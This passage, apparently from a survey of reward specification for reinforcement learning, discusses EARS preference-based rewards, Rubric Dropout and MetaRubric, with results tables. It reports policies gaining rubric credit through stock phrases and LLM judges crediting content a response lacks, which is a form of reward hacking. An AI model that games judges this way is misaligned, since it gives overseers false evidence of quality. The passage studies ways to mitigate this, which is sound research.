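With an intent parser, the likelihood could come from the parser's measured error rates instead of the assumption about designers. If 30% of travellers have a deadline and the parser drops it 10% of the time, about 4% of specifications without a deadline, or 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), come from travellers who have one. The cheap flight then has the higher average value. The worst-case planner would still protect the 4%, but everyone else would pay 30 more than necessary. Both planners also need a list of possible intentions that includes deadlines. Otherwise,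 the late flight looks safe under every intention considered.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

EARS, the method mentioned earlier that derives a reward from preference labels, replaces one large translation with many small judgments. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes two stages. In the first, two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. In the second, EARS creates pairs of outcomes by choosing random values for the features, and a person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair.

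For flights, the features could be price and lateness, and the reward could be −a × price − b × late, where "late" is 1 for an arrival after noon. If the user prefers the flight at 120 to the late one at 90, b must be more than 30a. If the user prefers the flight at 200 to the late one, b must be more than 110a. Each answer narrows the possible weights, and EARS then looks for the pair on which the weights that still fit disagree most. This is the same principle as asking a user about the input on which two translations differ.

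The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving. They measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the true reward's ranking. They also tried the simplest kind of intent parser, which asks a language model to write the reward function directly. With this method, even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often gave no better result than no description.

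EARS can't recover a condition that the first stage leaves out. For example, if lateness isn't a feature, no comparison can include it. The version that uses labels from a language model also assumes the labels have no random errors, so one wrong answer can exclude the correct weights. The extra computation is mainly model calls, but EARS needs no runs in the real environment, which matters when a trial could harm a patient.

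### Rubrics that change during training

Rubric Dropout keeps the rubric as written but computes the reward at each training step from a random subset of its criteria, usually leaving out 30% to 50%. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion.

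These are the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B on new questions. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, and it mainly slows the decline. With half of the criteria removed, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than using the full rubric. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

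Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is removed with probability 0.5, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and removed each group as a unit, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout can't correct a translation error. It only removes criteria, so a rubric that omits the interest rate will still omit it. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, a response's average advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is 1 − f times its advantage under the full rubric. The reward therefore still favours the same responses on average. Dropout also adds noise, which is largest for responses whose advantage comes from one heavily weighted criterion.

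*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changes the wording and weights of the criteria as training proceeds. Fan and Yoon designed this method after finding that judges often give credit for content that a response doesn't contain. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit and had a model delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required asking where a patient lived, and the judge credited a response that only mentioned regional differences in guidelines.

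Under MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest score counts. After each training stage, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It may also reword an unclear criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts the new wording only if verdicts on 20 held-out cases move closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

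On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% after ordinary training and 78.4% with MetaRubric. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, it scored 10.6% and 13.0%, respectively. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm that does not change the rubric, reached 76.6% on PubMedQA and 13.3% on the HealthBench-Hard criteria. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

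When Fan and Yoon retrained the model from the start with the final rubric, it scored 9.0% on HealthBench-Hard, little better than the untrained model's 8.8%. A better final specification therefore doesn't fully explain why the revisions helped. They suggest that the revisions help because they address the errors the policy is making at the time. Changing the rubric during training makes auditing harder, because a reviewer who reads only the final rubric can't tell what the policy was rewarded for earlier.

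MetaRubric's revisions must preserve each requirement. This stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it also prevents MetaRubric from adding a condition that the original rubric lacked. CALIF, the correction for constraint checks, does account for something missing from the specification, because its bonus depends on the task that was left out. In MetaRubric, GPT-5.4-mini acts as the training judge, proposes and reviews the revisions, and supplies the panel's reference verdicts, so its misinterpretations can pass every stage.
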